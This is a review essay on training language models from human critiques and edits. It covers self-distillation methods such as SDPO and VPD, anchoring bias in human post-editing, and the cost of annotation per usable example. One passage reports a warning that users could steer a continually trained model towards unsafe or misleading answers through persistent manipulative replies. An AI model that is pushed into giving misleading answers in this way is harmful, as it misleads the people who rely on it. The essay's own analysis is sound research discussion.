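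The editor also had explicit rules, so it was clear where each fault began. The writers who edited AI prose often marked different passages, so the "first fault" would depend on who was reading. Concentrating the loss on edited spans makes this worse because it gives a mistaken or idiosyncratic edit full weight, while full SFT dilutes it along with the good ones. Unsupported additions like the doctors' would probably do more damage under this loss unless someone filters them out first.

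### A critique as the teacher

ILF gets its replacement words from a refinement, but self-distillation can do without one. The student sees only the prompt $x$, and the self-teacher also sees the critique $f$. The difference between the log-probabilities they give a token of the draft $y$ is that token's score:

$$A_t = \log \pi(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the draft before token $t$. Suppose the student assigns "2" in "2 pm" a probability of 0.6, and the self-teacher, with "3 pm, not 2 pm" in its prompt, assigns it 0.03. The score is $\ln(0.03/0.6) \approx -3$, so training makes "2" less likely. When the two probabilities are equal, the score is zero.

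The usual alternative is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a prompt and compares their rewards. If two of eight answers are right, every token in a right answer gets $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$ and every token in a wrong one gets $-0.25$, including the tokens that were fine. If all eight are wrong, every token gets zero and the model learns nothing from that group. For a problem the model solves 5% of the time, this happens in about 66% of groups ($0.95^8$).

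### Three ways to use the feedback

Song and colleagues keep the refinement. Their method, RLTF-SD, adds a term to ordinary reinforcement learning that makes a refinement $y_1$ more or less probable as a first answer, with the weight

$$R(y_1) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R(y_0^j)$$

where $R$ is the reward and $y_0^1, \dots, y_0^N$ are the drafts. Subtracting the drafts' average matters. If two of eight drafts are right and the critiques make all eight refinements right, each refinement gets a weight of 0.75. Subtracting the refinements' own average would give them all zero, just when the critiques had worked perfectly. Unlike ILF, the method also learns from refinements that fail.

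The critic was Qwen3-235B and the learner was Llama 3.1 8B, which is about thirty times smaller. On logic puzzles about who is lying, the learner's accuracy reached 80%, compared with 37% for GRPO. The method did worse when Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a statement that the answer was correct or incorrect, so the content of the critiques mattered. But the critiques may have included the larger model's own solutions to the puzzles, which a human critic may not have.

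Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use the token scores directly. Their method, SDPO, minimises the divergence between student and self-teacher at every position of the draft:

$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big)$$

Each update trains only the student and keeps the self-teacher fixed. The feedback consists of error messages from running the program and a correct program from the model's other attempts, if there is one, with no written critiques. On recent competition problems from LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B scored 48.8% with this method and 41.2% with GRPO.

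Error messages alone did not produce that lead. In a shorter run, error messages gave 39.9%, correct programs gave 42.6%, and the two together gave 48.3%. The GRPO run was longer, so the comparison is rough, but written feedback alone had no visible advantage over a pass/fail score.

In SDPO, nothing teaches the self-teacher to make good use of feedback. Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation*, add that step. Their method, VPD, measures how much more probable a whole answer becomes once its feedback $C$ is in the prompt:

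$$\tilde r(y) = \beta \log \frac{q(y \mid x, C)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

Here $q$ is the self-teacher. One step trains it to raise $\tilde r$ for answers that passed and lower it for answers that failed. Ordinary preference pairs don't work for this, because each answer has its own feedback, so the two answers in a pair would not share a prompt. The other step trains the student towards the improved self-teacher, as SDPO does. The best schedule used five student updates per teacher update.

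| Method | Source of feedback | Result (GRPO in parentheses) | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLTF-SD | Critiques by a much larger model | Logic puzzles 80% (37%), MATH500 55% (53%) | Small gains in mathematics |
| SDPO | Error messages, the model's own correct answers | Programming 48.8% (41.2%) | New problems, small models |
| VPD | The same, or critiques by the model itself | Programming 49.6% (45.6%), science 77.2% (73.1%) | Mathematics, models without instruction training |

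The rows can't be ranked against each other because the models and tasks differ. Even the two programming results are hard to compare. With the same model and benchmark, GRPO scored 41.2% in the first paper and 45.6% in the second, and SDPO's lead over GRPO was 7.6 points in the first and 1.7 in the second.

Li and colleagues report that on mathematics, training with SDPO collapsed, training with VPD also collapsed but later, and GRPO did best. The same happened with models that had not yet learned to follow instructions, presumably because they can't interpret the feedback in their prompts.

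### Critiques against a pass/fail score

A more basic problem with SDPO's programming result is that Hübotter and colleagues evaluated the model on the same 131 problems they trained it on. They used half of each problem's tests for training and the full set for evaluation. *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trained on half of the problems and evaluated on the other half.

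| Change in accuracy on new problems | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B | +2.6 | −9.9 |

SDPO still gained 17 to 18 points on the training problems under tests it had not seen, so it had learned to solve those particular problems. Each half has only about 65 problems, so a half-point change is too small to be meaningful, but GRPO did better with all three models. VPD used the same test setup as SDPO, so its programming score is open to the same objection.

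The science results are more reliable because they came from separate test questions. Adhinarta and colleagues found SDPO and GRPO about equally good within the subject used for training, but SDPO made the model worse in other areas. Training on chemistry with SDPO lowered accuracy in the other areas by an average of 16.6 points, while GRPO raised it by 1.6.

Theory suggests why. Self-distillation pushes the model in the same direction as reinforcement learning if the self-teacher is the original model reweighted towards high-reward answers, with probabilities proportional to $\pi(y \mid x)\exp(R(y)/\beta)$. But a self-teacher with a correct program in its prompt also gives higher probability to that program's phrasing and approach, which have nothing to do with the reward. Adhinarta and colleagues compared the two directions on new problems and found that SDPO often pushed the model away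 from the direction that would have raised the reward.

*One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of self-distillation in mathematics, identifies the main failure as a narrower range of reasoning paths that a model can produce. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Thinking Collapse in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) traces this narrowing to the passages where the student is most uncertain. Hübotter and colleagues had counted shorter reasoning, with fewer uses of "Wait" and "Hmm", as an advantage of SDPO. Shorter reasoning may be an advantage on easy questions, but those words often come just before a model corrects itself.

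Written feedback helps most clearly before the first success, when a pass/fail score gives the model nothing to learn from. Hübotter and colleagues ran SDPO on nine very hard programming problems, one at a time. Within 2,750 attempts it found a solution in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling from the unchanged model. Nine problems is a small sample, but the goal was to solve those particular problems, so the objection about new problems does not apply.

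### What the critique has to contain

A self-teacher can miss the mistake in a draft even when its prompt contains the right answer. In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) measured how far its probabilities shifted at the first error in a draft, compared with correct passages of the same draft. When Qwen3-1.7B was given a reference solution, the shift was practically zero, between −0.17 and 0.14 standard deviations. When it was given a critique by GPT-5.2 instead, the shift was between 0.75 and 0.99.

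GPT-5.2 had seen the same reference solution, so it contributed a comparison of that solution with the draft rather than a new answer. When Qwen3-1.7B wrote the critiques itself, the shift was only 0.16 to 0.25. GPT-5.2 was also one of two judges of what counted as an error, which may slightly inflate the results for its critiques. This is encouraging for human feedback when the critic can point to the faulty step, but someone who can see only that a program prints the wrong total leaves the model to find the error.

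The form of the critique matters too. Kara and Ersoy had a 32-billion-parameter model copy the correct steps of each mathematical solution word for word and rewrite the first wrong one. Self-distillation from these critiques gave an average accuracy of 35.8%, against 30.6% with reference solutions and 19.7% with GRPO. The test had only 30 problems, and they picked each method's best checkpoint on those same problems, so the five-point lead over reference solutions could easily be due to chance.

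Another possible cause of the larger lead over GRPO is that the self-teacher ran in Qwen's "thinking" mode and the student did not. In a similar method, Adhinarta and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from passing on the thinking style, and little from the reference solution.

When the critic called a step correct without repeating it, the self-teacher's probabilities for that step fell, so training would have discouraged correct work. People who write critiques don't copy out the parts they like, whereas an edited answer repeats what the editor accepted and changes the rest. Human edits might therefore make better prompts for a self-teacher than human critiques, but none of these experiments tested them.

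### Replies from real users

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) ran the nearest test with human feedback in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*. They used users' follow-up messages from 14,000 real chatbot conversations, selected for signs of dissatisfaction or requests for changes. The self-teacher was given the user's next message. When that message was "I said YES or NO only", for example, SDPO gave lower scores to the superfluous words in the earlier answer.

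| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B before | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (general questions) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena Hard v2 (hard questions) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena Hard v2 (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |

The gains are small. AlpacaEval scores in NVIDIA's experiments had standard errors of 1.2 to 1.7 points, so a 2.6-point rise is not decisive by itself, though all four scores moved in the same direction. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval and lost 1.2 on the hard questions. Older OpenAI models, not the models being trained, wrote the answers in these conversations, which probably weakened the signal. Kleine Buening and colleagues also showed that a model can adapt quickly to individual tastes, but a language model played the user in those experiments.

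For these methods to work on human critiques in general, each critique must be correct, show where the fault is, and call for a change the model could have made from the prompt alone. If a critique contains information that was not in the prompt, the model learns to state facts it has no access to, as the models trained on doctors' edits did.

The method also cannot distinguish honest complaints from manipulative ones. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could steer a continually trained model towards unsafe behaviour through their replies. An unrelated reply produces scores near zero and does little harm, but a persistent request for a misleading answer produces a strong signal, and training would push the model towards giving that answer.

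## How a draft influences the person who edits it

Most methods that learn from edits treat the words an editor left alone as words the editor accepts. This is reasonable if the editor considered a sentence and liked it, but less so if the editor kept it only because it was there and would have written something else on a blank page.

### Four reasons to leave a sentence alone

An editor may keep a sentence simply because it is good. Four other causes can also keep an edited answer close to its draft, and each needs a different remedy.

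| Cause | Why the text survives | What should weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring, in the psychological sense | Reading the draft shifts the editor's own idea of a good answer | Settling on an answer before seeing the draft |
| Saving effort | The editor would prefer something else but not enough to type it | Making approval take as much work as a change |
| Trust in the machine | The editor assumes the model knows better | Hiding the source of the draft |
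| Instructions | The rules ask for small changes | Changing the rules |

People who write about editing often use "anchoring" for all of a draft's influence on its editor, but psychologists use the word more narrowly. In 1974 Tversky and Kahneman showed that people's numerical estimates drift towards a number they have just seen, even one that carries no information. An editor who keeps a sentence to save effort, knowing it could be better, is not anchored in this sense, because an anchored editor believes the result is good.

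Instructions to editors are easy to overlook because they appear only in a dataset's guidelines. For *Beemo* (Artemova, Lucas and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that tests detectors of AI text, 25 experienced editors revised answers from ten open models. The guidelines recommended changing 20–40% of each answer, but this range was "not strict". The editors changed about 70% on average. They found the range hard to keep to because rewriting a whole section often worked better than patching it.

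Another of Beemo's rules probably did more to keep edits moderate. The researchers discarded any answer that an editor marked "Already perfect" or "Too bad". In the experiment on programs, Chen and colleagues went further by asking for minimal repairs and capping their edit distance. The short distances in that dataset are therefore very little evidence about the annotators' psychology.

Beemo also includes answers that other people wrote to the same prompts without seeing a draft. The average edit distance from the draft was 131 for the edited answers and 199 for the independent ones. The draft's influence on editors presumably explains some of this gap. But the independent answers came from an older dataset with different writers and were shorter on average, so the gap isn't a reliable measure of that influence.

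### Editing a summary or writing one

Lai, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2022), in *An Exploration of Post-Editing Effectiveness in Text Summarization*, compared editing with unaided writing in a controlled experiment. They hired 72 freelancers with experience in writing, journalism or communication. Half of them summarised ten Reddit posts each, and the other half summarised ten British news articles each. Within each half, 12 people wrote from scratch, 12 edited summaries by a model called Pegasus, and 12 edited summaries by people. The Reddit users had written the human summaries of their own posts, and the human summaries of the news articles were the journalists' introductory sentences.

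The researchers matched the groups for reading speed and did not reveal where the drafts came from. Separate crowdworkers then rated the quality of every summary.

| | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Unaided summaries were best | No significant difference between the three groups |
| Time | Editing a human draft took longest | Editing a model's draft was fastest on average, but no single comparison was significant |
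| Difficulty | Human drafts were harder to work with than the model's | No significant difference |

Editing improved the drafts for both kinds of document, but whether it was better than writing from scratch depended on what the draft offered. Many of the Reddit users' summaries were badly written or included details missing from the post, and raters scored them below the model's. Half the participants who read news articles mentioned that they lacked background knowledge, for instance about cricket or the British government, compared with 8% of those who read Reddit posts. A draft gave these news readers a starting point they could not easily have produced themselves.

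The amount of editing was not strongly related to the quality of the draft. Some people rewrote good and bad drafts alike, and others barely changed either. Edit distance was also an unreliable measure of draft quality among the professional writers who edited AI prose.

One participant said, "I would defer to the information given in the provided summaries". Journalists had written those summaries of news articles, so an editor can defer to human writing too, although this participant may have assumed that a machine wrote them. Another found that the draft "clouded" their memory of the passage, which sounds more like anchoring than laziness.

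With 12 people in each group, a few unusually slow or gifted writers could account for some of the differences. Pegasus is also weak by current standards. Drafts from a recent model would contain fewer errors, so editing may now have a smaller disadvantage on Reddit posts, or none. Editors might well defer more to such drafts.

### What translators keep

Translators have corrected machine output for decades, so many edited translations are available to compare with unaided ones. *Post-editese* (2019) compared the two in three datasets covering five translation directions. The edited translations had a less varied vocabulary than the unaided ones, and their sentence lengths were closer to those of the source text. Some edited translations fell between unaided translations and raw machine output in variety of vocabulary and in sequences of parts of speech, as we would expect if the draft pulls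 the editor towards it. These comparisons don't show which of the four causes was at work.

Highlighting gives a better clue, because it changes where editors look without changing the draft. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, had 24 professional translators correct machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. Some saw plain text. Others saw coloured highlights on passages that might be wrong, chosen by one of two automatic methods or from the edits of earlier translators. (Another 18 professionals supplied those earlier edits and judged quality.)

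| Share of the text changed | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | 5% | 12–16% |
| Dutch | 14% | 9–11% |

Highlights more than doubled the amount of editing in Italian and cut it by about a third in Dutch. The Dutch translators seem to have concentrated on the marked passages. When the highlights came from earlier translators' edits, highlighted text was 4.3 times as likely to change as the rest. For Dutch translators who saw no highlights, the same passages were 2.6 times as likely to change. The extra edits in Italian were not concentrated in this way.

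Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural differences may explain the contrast. But each combination of language and highlighting had only three translators, and individuals varied greatly in how readily they left a sentence unchanged. If the three Italian translators who worked without highlights happened to edit lightly, that would produce much of the same pattern.

The researchers had also planted 13 serious errors, such as a reversed number or a negated statement. Translators with highlights corrected 16–20% more of them. Editors would not choose to keep such errors, so those who left them in place had missed them. For training, inattention is the most worrying reason for draft text to survive, because a plain mistake then appears to have been approved.

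### Do models edit more freely than people?

A developer could have a model do the editing to try to avoid these problems, but in one study models changed more of the passages than people did. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot, 2026) compared human and model editing on translations of 960 English passages into 54 languages. Human editors changed 52.2% of the passages (42.8% by a different average in the same paper). Six language models, told to edit "if necessary", changed between 87% and 99%.

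This contrast doesn't measure anchoring in people, because the drafts came from professional human translators and leaving a good translation alone is the right decision. Most of the models' extra changes also didn't help. On an automatic error score where lower is better, the unedited drafts averaged 3.0. The largest Gemma model lowered this to 2.8 or 2.9, the Qwen models raised it to between 3.3 and 3.5, and the OLMo models raised it above 5. The score compares each text with the human editors' final version, which puts heavy rewriting at a disadvantage, but an increase as large as the OLMo models' is hard to explain that way.

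The models were also slightly more likely to revise a free translation, while people were slightly more likely to revise one that followed the English word for word. These correlations are all 0.1 or less in absolute value.

Models don't always over-edit, and how much they change evidently depends on their training and prompt. NVIDIA's first edit model returned about 30% of its drafts unchanged. In Beemo, GPT-4o changed about 60% of each answer, less than the human experts did, and Llama 3.1 changed about 80%.

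When language models edit a draft, they pull it towards the way models write. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) used 86 essays that people had written and then revised after expert feedback in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. When models revised the same first drafts using the same feedback, they moved the essays much further from the originals than the human writers had. Different models moved them in the same direction, and the results were less varied. Replacing human editors with models therefore makes the edited text less close to the draft, but closer to a style the models share.

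### Writing that should sound like its author

People might resist a draft's influence more when the text is personal. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, tested this with 81 people on tasks such as writing wedding vows, eulogies and letters of apology. Each person listed details for every task. They then wrote some of the texts alone, and for the others they edited a draft that an OpenAI model wrote from their details.

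A separate model measured how similar two texts were in style. Editing moved the drafts 0.55 standard deviations closer to the editor's own unaided writing. This shift was towards the individual editor's style, not just towards human writing in general. One participant changed "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" to "an amazing man". The edited texts were still closer to the AI's style than to their editors' own, by 1.43 standard deviations. They were also more similar to other people's edited texts than to the same person's unaided writing.

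The editors did not notice that their edited texts still differed from their own style, and rated them as just as true to it as the texts they had written alone. A wish to save effort can't explain this by itself, since an editor who was only saving effort should have known that the text still sounded wrong. The editors may have anchored on the draft, or the style measure may pick up features people don't care about.

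Baumler and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their comparison with each person's own style. The edited and unaided texts answered different tasks, and a person may write an apology differently from wedding vows, so the comparison could exaggerate the stylistic distance between the two sets of texts. This matters less for their finding about variety, which compares different people's texts within each condition. Different people's edited texts were far more alike than their unaided texts, though less alike than the raw drafts.

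When asked how they would like to write such texts in future, 58 participants chose editing a draft, 20 chose writing alone, and 3 chose using the AI's text as it was.

### A draft that hardly survived

Editors sometimes keep almost none of a draft. In *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing*, Yu, Mathew and Wang (2026) built a system that drafts tender responses, the long forms that companies fill in to bid for public contracts. In one case, a professional worked from the system's draft and the company submitted the result. The median submitted answer kept 1.2% of the draft's wording, the mean was 8.7%, and no answer kept more than half. The pricing answers kept nothing because the system had left placeholders there for a person to fill.

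The overlap was larger as a share of the person's final answers, with about 20.5% of their text also appearing in the draft. The two figures differ because the draft was much longer than the final answers. Yu and colleagues excluded the wording of the blank form because its questions appear in both documents and had inflated the overlap to 38.8%.

The low figures count only shared runs of ten words, so an editor who kept every argument in the same order but changed one word in every eight would score zero. The figures therefore rule out large-scale copying, but not a strong influence on what the answers said and how they were organised.

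In this case, a professional with a stake in the outcome discarded most of a machine's wording, which counts against any claim that editors always stay close to the draft they are given. One document and one editor can't show how often this happens or why it happened here. The draft may have been poor, the editor may have been unusually independent, or tenders may require knowledge that the system lacked.

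A much larger set of documents suggests that editors often either keep a suggested sentence nearly intact or write a new one instead. Han, Radford and colleagues (2017), in *Post-edit Analysis of Collective Biography Generation*, studied 10,320 short biographies that people had assembled from sentences suggested by a template-based system. Editors left 95% of the words unchanged in the sentences they kept, but 60% of the words in the finished biographies belonged to new sentences.

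The 95% figure depends partly on how Han and colleagues defined a kept sentence. They counted a sentence as kept only if it was at least 80% similar to a suggestion, so a heavily edited suggestion counted as a new sentence. About half of the new sentences had some overlap with a suggestion. Even so, the figures are a reason not to treat a single average edit distance as a description of how people edit.

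### A test that measures the pull

To measure how far a draft pulls its editors, researchers need to know what the same people would have produced without it. They can take a set of prompts and randomly assign each person to edit draft A, edit draft B or write unaided. Let $s(e, A)$ be the similarity of a finished answer $e$ to draft A, and let $\bar{s}_A$, $\bar{s}_B$ and $\bar{s}_0$ be its averages over people who saw draft A, draft B and no draft. The total pull of draft A is then

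$$\bar{s}_A - \bar{s}_0 = (\bar{s}_A - \bar{s}_B) + (\bar{s}_B - \bar{s}_0)$$

The first bracket measures how much A's own peculiarities influence the editor. The second measures the influence of features that A and B share, such as a style common to most models. The unaided group is needed because a draft and its edit could match closely simply because both are correct. Draft B is needed to separate the influence of the shared features from that of A's peculiarities.

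Berzak, Huang and colleagues ran this test on grammar in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016). Five trained students worked on 360 sentences, marking which other word each word depends on and how. In "you need help", for instance, "help" is the object of "need". For each sentence, one student worked from scratch and another reviewed the result. Two more corrected the output of two automatic parsers, Turbo and RBG, and the fifth judged the final versions. The table shows how often each parser's original output agreed with each version.

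| How people made the final version | Agreement with Turbo | Agreement with RBG |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, then reviewed | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| By correcting Turbo | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| By correcting RBG | 84.4% | 87.9% |

Turbo's total pull was 6.9 points, of which 4.7 were specific to Turbo and 2.1 were common to both parsers (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding). RBG's was 5.8 points, split almost evenly between the specific and common parts. The two parsers scored equally well against the versions made from scratch, but each scored clearly higher than the other against versions corrected from its own output.

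The corrections were also worse. The judge preferred the version made from scratch in 57–64% of the cases where the two differed.

This design rules out some explanations other than anchoring. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a program had produced the annotations, so trust in the machine should have played little part. Their instructions were to change anything they disagreed with, with no limit on the number of changes. They had to mark every word as approved or corrected, which made it harder to skip a word without looking. Approving was still quicker than correcting, so part of the effect comes from saving effort rather than from anchoring.

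Even the baseline involved a draft, because a second student reviewed what the first had done from scratch. The reviewers agreed with the first student on 94.8% of the words. In a separate experiment on newspaper sentences, two students who worked independently agreed on only 88.3%. The comparison is rough because the texts differ, but it suggests that people accept much of a draft regardless of who made it. High agreement among editors of the same draft is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

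The test is harder to run on ordinary prose because two good answers may share few words, so researchers would need to compare facts and structure as well as wording. Lai and colleagues have publicly released suitable data, with an unaided summary, an edited model summary and an edited human summary of each document. They used it to compare quality and speed.

Further experimental conditions could separate the causes. Telling half the editors that a person wrote the draft would test the effect of trust, and paying editors for each fault they correct would test the effect of effort.

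### When the pull does harm

A simple comparison shows when editing still gives a better training target than writing. Suppose a draft has $d$ faults, the editor misses a share $m$ of them, and the same person would make $u$ faults when writing alone. Ignoring any new faults that the editor adds, the edited answer is cleaner when

$$m d < u$$

If a draft has four faults and the editor misses 30% of them, an average of 1.2 remain. Editing the draft therefore gives a better result for someone who would make two faults writing unaided, but a worse one for someone who would make only one. This fits Lai and colleagues' results, where drafts were least harmful to people summarising news they did not understand. Better models produce drafts with fewer faults, though editors may miss a larger share of them if they stop expecting mistakes.

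The count treats all faults alike and does not measure how varied the answers are. If thousands of edited answers keep the same phrases, SFT teaches the model to continue using them, even when no single answer is wrong. Faults that remain after editing also add to the error floor that partial edits impose on SFT. Preference pairs do not reinforce these faults in the same way, but do not correct them either.

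An edit that stays close to the draft also stays near the model's own distribution, which may make it easier to learn from, although the evidence for this is mixed. In the experiment on programs, relying on such edits was reasonable because every repair had to pass unit tests, so a serious error was unlikely to go unnoticed. Summaries, essays and medical notes have no such tests, so I expect the harm from missed errors to outweigh the benefit of staying close to the draft.

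The clearest harm is in evaluation. If a developer corrects a model's drafts and then uses the edited answers as the standard for scoring models, that model will get inflated scores, as Turbo and RBG did. Answers that people wrote unaided make a safer test set, even when edited ones are good enough for training.

### Remedies and their evidence

Highlighting likely errors has the most direct experimental support, because it led translators to correct more of the planted mistakes. It did not make them consistently faster, and they disliked it; one called the highlights "more of an eye distraction". Most also said the highlights had not influenced them, which their edits contradict. Since highlights may draw attention away from everything else, they are better suited to catching serious errors than to improving style.

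Berzak and colleagues propose comparing several drafts to decide where it is safe to show one. When a reviewer had approved something that only one parser produced, the judge preferred the version made from scratch in 74–85% of cases. When both parsers had produced it, that figure fell to 52–58%. Berzak and colleagues therefore suggest that people review the parts on which parsers agree and do the rest from scratch, but they did not test this combined procedure. With language models, it might work for checking facts, but models share many stylistic habits, so agreement between them is weak evidence that a phrase is good.

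Writing an answer before seeing the draft should weaken anchoring, since the person already has an answer in mind. At least one participant in Lai and colleagues' study did this unprompted. Nobody measured whether it helped, and it requires most of the labour that editing is supposed to save. Editors could do less work by noting only the main points of their answer before the draft appears.

Editors who can reject a draft, as in Beemo, don't have to patch an answer that they should replace. But the dataset then lacks the hardest cases unless someone writes those answers from scratch. Using separate pools of critics and editors also helps, because a critic can object to text that the editor would have kept. However, the critics read the same draft and may be anchored to it too.

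The roles can also be reversed, so that the person writes and the model comments. *AnchoredAI* (2025) describes a system that attaches each model comment to a particular passage of the writer's text. ("Anchoring" in its title refers to this attachment, not to anchoring bias.) Its users pasted in fewer words, changed a smaller share of their documents and felt more in control than people who used a chat window. This protects the writer's own wording, but the resulting training data consists of human answers revised with a model's help and contains no corrections of anything the model wrote.

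## What a usable example costs, and when a model can replace the person

Annotation companies quote a price for each critique or edit, but many critiques and edits never reach the training set. The cost of a usable example is the developer's total spending divided by the number of examples that pass every check and filter.

### What the quoted price leaves out

Suppose a developer buys $n$ annotations at a price $p$ each, a share $s$ of them ends in a usable example, and the project has fixed costs $K$. The cost per usable example is

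$$\frac{np + K}{ns} = \frac{p}{s} + \frac{K}{ns}$$

If an annotation costs $10 and half of them survive, each usable example costs at least $20. The quoted price usually omits:

- work that the developer pays for and then rejects
- the time of the people who check the annotations
- the human repairs needed to train a refinement model, if the method uses one
- critiques that no refinement manages to put into practice

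Checking can be a large item. Artemova and colleagues had two lead editors who reviewed every text that the 25 editors of Beemo submitted.

Someone also has to find drafts worth correcting, which gets harder as models improve. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, had this problem with the translation model described in *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026). After its first stage of training, the model translated more than 90% of the training documents without a major error. A person reading randomly chosen drafts would have to read more than ten, on average, to find one with a major error.

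### When a critique is cheaper than a repair

Of the studies covered here, only the one on short Python programs gives enough figures for a full cost calculation. Chen and colleagues paid an average of $23 per program for both a critique and the annotator's own repair. Each program took 27 minutes on average, so the cost was about $51 an hour, though a tenth of the programs took 4 minutes or less.

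The refinement model learned from the annotations for 44 tasks. It then used the critiques for another 128 tasks to write refinements, and 78 of those tasks produced a training example. In dollars, each example cost

$$\frac{(44 + 128) \times 23}{78} \approx 51$$

A human repair used directly as a training example cost $23. A usable example from the refinement model cost $51, of which about $13 went to training the model and $38 to annotation (the price of one annotation divided by the 61% yield).

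These figures are too low if the annotation company also charged for rejected work. The annotators worked on 321 tasks, and 195 annotations passed the researchers' checks. If each of the 321 tasks cost $23, a human repair cost about $38 and a refinement about $83. Neither figure includes computing costs or the hours the researchers spent checking critiques by hand.

The comparison is also unfair to critiques, because the method did not need human repairs for the 128 tasks. Let $f$ be the price of a critique alone and $r$ the price of a repair alone. In a large project, the cost of training the refinement model is spread over so many examples that it hardly matters. A refinement then costs $f/0.61$ and a human repair costs $r$, so critiques are cheaper only if

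$$f < 0.61\,r$$

If the two prices add up to $23, the critique has to cost less than about $8.70. At the study's actual size, that limit falls to about $3.80 because the 44 training tasks still have a large effect.

Nobody timed critiques and repairs separately. Chen and colleagues assumed that a critique is often less work, since a repair may also involve restructuring the code, reading documentation and running tests. But both start with finding the fault. Suppose, as an invented example, that the 27 minutes consisted of 12 to find the fault, 3 to describe it and 12 to fix it. A critique alone would take 15 minutes and a repair alone 24, a ratio of 0.625. The critique would take slightly too long, even though describing the fault takes a quarter as long as fixing it.

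The inequality depends on a 61% yield, cheap computing, and human repairs passing the checks as often as the critiques do. It also depends on a refinement teaching the model as much as a repair, which is roughly what the study found. The annotators chose programs that looked easy to fix, which made the repairs cheap and probably raised the yield.

A better refinement model would change the result most. The study used a small model from 2022, and a current one would presumably carry out more of the critiques correctly, perhaps without needing the 44 repairs first. If 95% of critiques led to a usable example, a critique would only have to cost slightly less than a repair to be the cheaper option. The critic can also be someone who is paid less than the repairer, such as a person who understands the company's accounts but can't program.

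### Longer answers favour critiques, until someone checks them

A beginner's program often needs only one new line, but a long report takes hours to write and minutes to criticise, so critiques should have a much larger advantage for reports. Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026), in *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, tested this at Microsoft with business briefs about listed companies. Finance professionals compared three AI-written answers to each query, chose the best and wrote what they liked and what they would improve. They received $15 for ten queries, which took 20 to 30 minutes.

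Ling and colleagues estimate that an expert would need two to four hours to write one such answer. At the same hourly pay of $30 to $45, the answer would cost $60 to $180, compared with $1.50 for a critique. Even if only one critique in 30 led to a usable answer, that answer would still cost less than most answers written from scratch.

However, the researchers collected about seven critiques per query in the main round, at a cost of about $11. They then paid 100 other professionals $15 each to rate the original and refined answers to 50 of the queries, which adds $30 per query. A refined version got the highest average rating on 32 of the 50. If "usable" means that the refined answer beat the original, each usable answer cost about $64:

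$$\frac{11 + 30}{0.64} \approx 64$$

That is at the bottom of the range for expert-written answers. Critiques probably keep some of their advantage, because most developers would pay for fewer than ten ratings per query and expert answers need checking too. But the checking cost almost three times as much as the critiques, and a quote for the critiques alone would not have included it. Nobody compared the refined answers with expert-written ones, and the two-to-four-hour figure is an estimate.

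### What other projects paid

| Project | What the people received | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Program repairs (Chen and colleagues) | $23 per critique and repair | $51 per refinement, $23 per human repair |
| Reddit summaries (Scheurer and colleagues) | Part of a $40,000 total | At most $8 per training post |
| LAMP (Chakrabarty and colleagues) | $100 per 25 paragraphs, about 3 hours' work | $4 per edited paragraph |
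| Business briefs (Ling and colleagues) | $15 per ten queries | $1.50 per critique |
| Beemo (Artemova and colleagues) | About $20 an hour | No price per text without editing times |

The $8 for summaries overstates the price of a critique, because the $40,000 that Scheurer and colleagues spent also paid for choices between summaries, ideal summaries written from scratch and all the human evaluations. The method kept one refinement for every critique, whether the refinement was good or bad, so its yield was 100% by definition. People judged that only 57.4% of the selected refinements addressed the critic's main point. Counting only those as usable would raise the maximum cost per usable example from $8 to about $14.

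Chakrabarty and colleagues paid professional writers about $33 an hour. The writers made about eight edits per paragraph, so each edit cost roughly 50 cents. This is cheap for expert work, partly because every paragraph was kept in the corpus. The writers disagreed about what to change, which suggests that a stricter project would have included a second opinion on each paragraph, at twice the price.

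HelpSteer3 can't be priced this way, because Wang and colleagues report the yields but not the total cost. Even a total would be hard to split between critiques and edits, because the same critiques trained one model and guided the editors whose work trained another. Early edits that ignored the critiques also had to be redone, which adds to the cost of each usable edit.

Edits that users make in the course of their own work require no paid annotation, but the developer still has to filter out those that reflect new information or a careless reading.

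### What experts charge in 2026

Specialists can cost far more than the people in these studies. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported in October that recruiters were advertising that rate for attorneys. That rate is near the top of the market. The median advertised rate on 5 December 2026 was $50 an hour, with a typical range of $35 to $150, according to AITraining.jobs's *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, a live listing from a job board that earns commission on some sign-ups.

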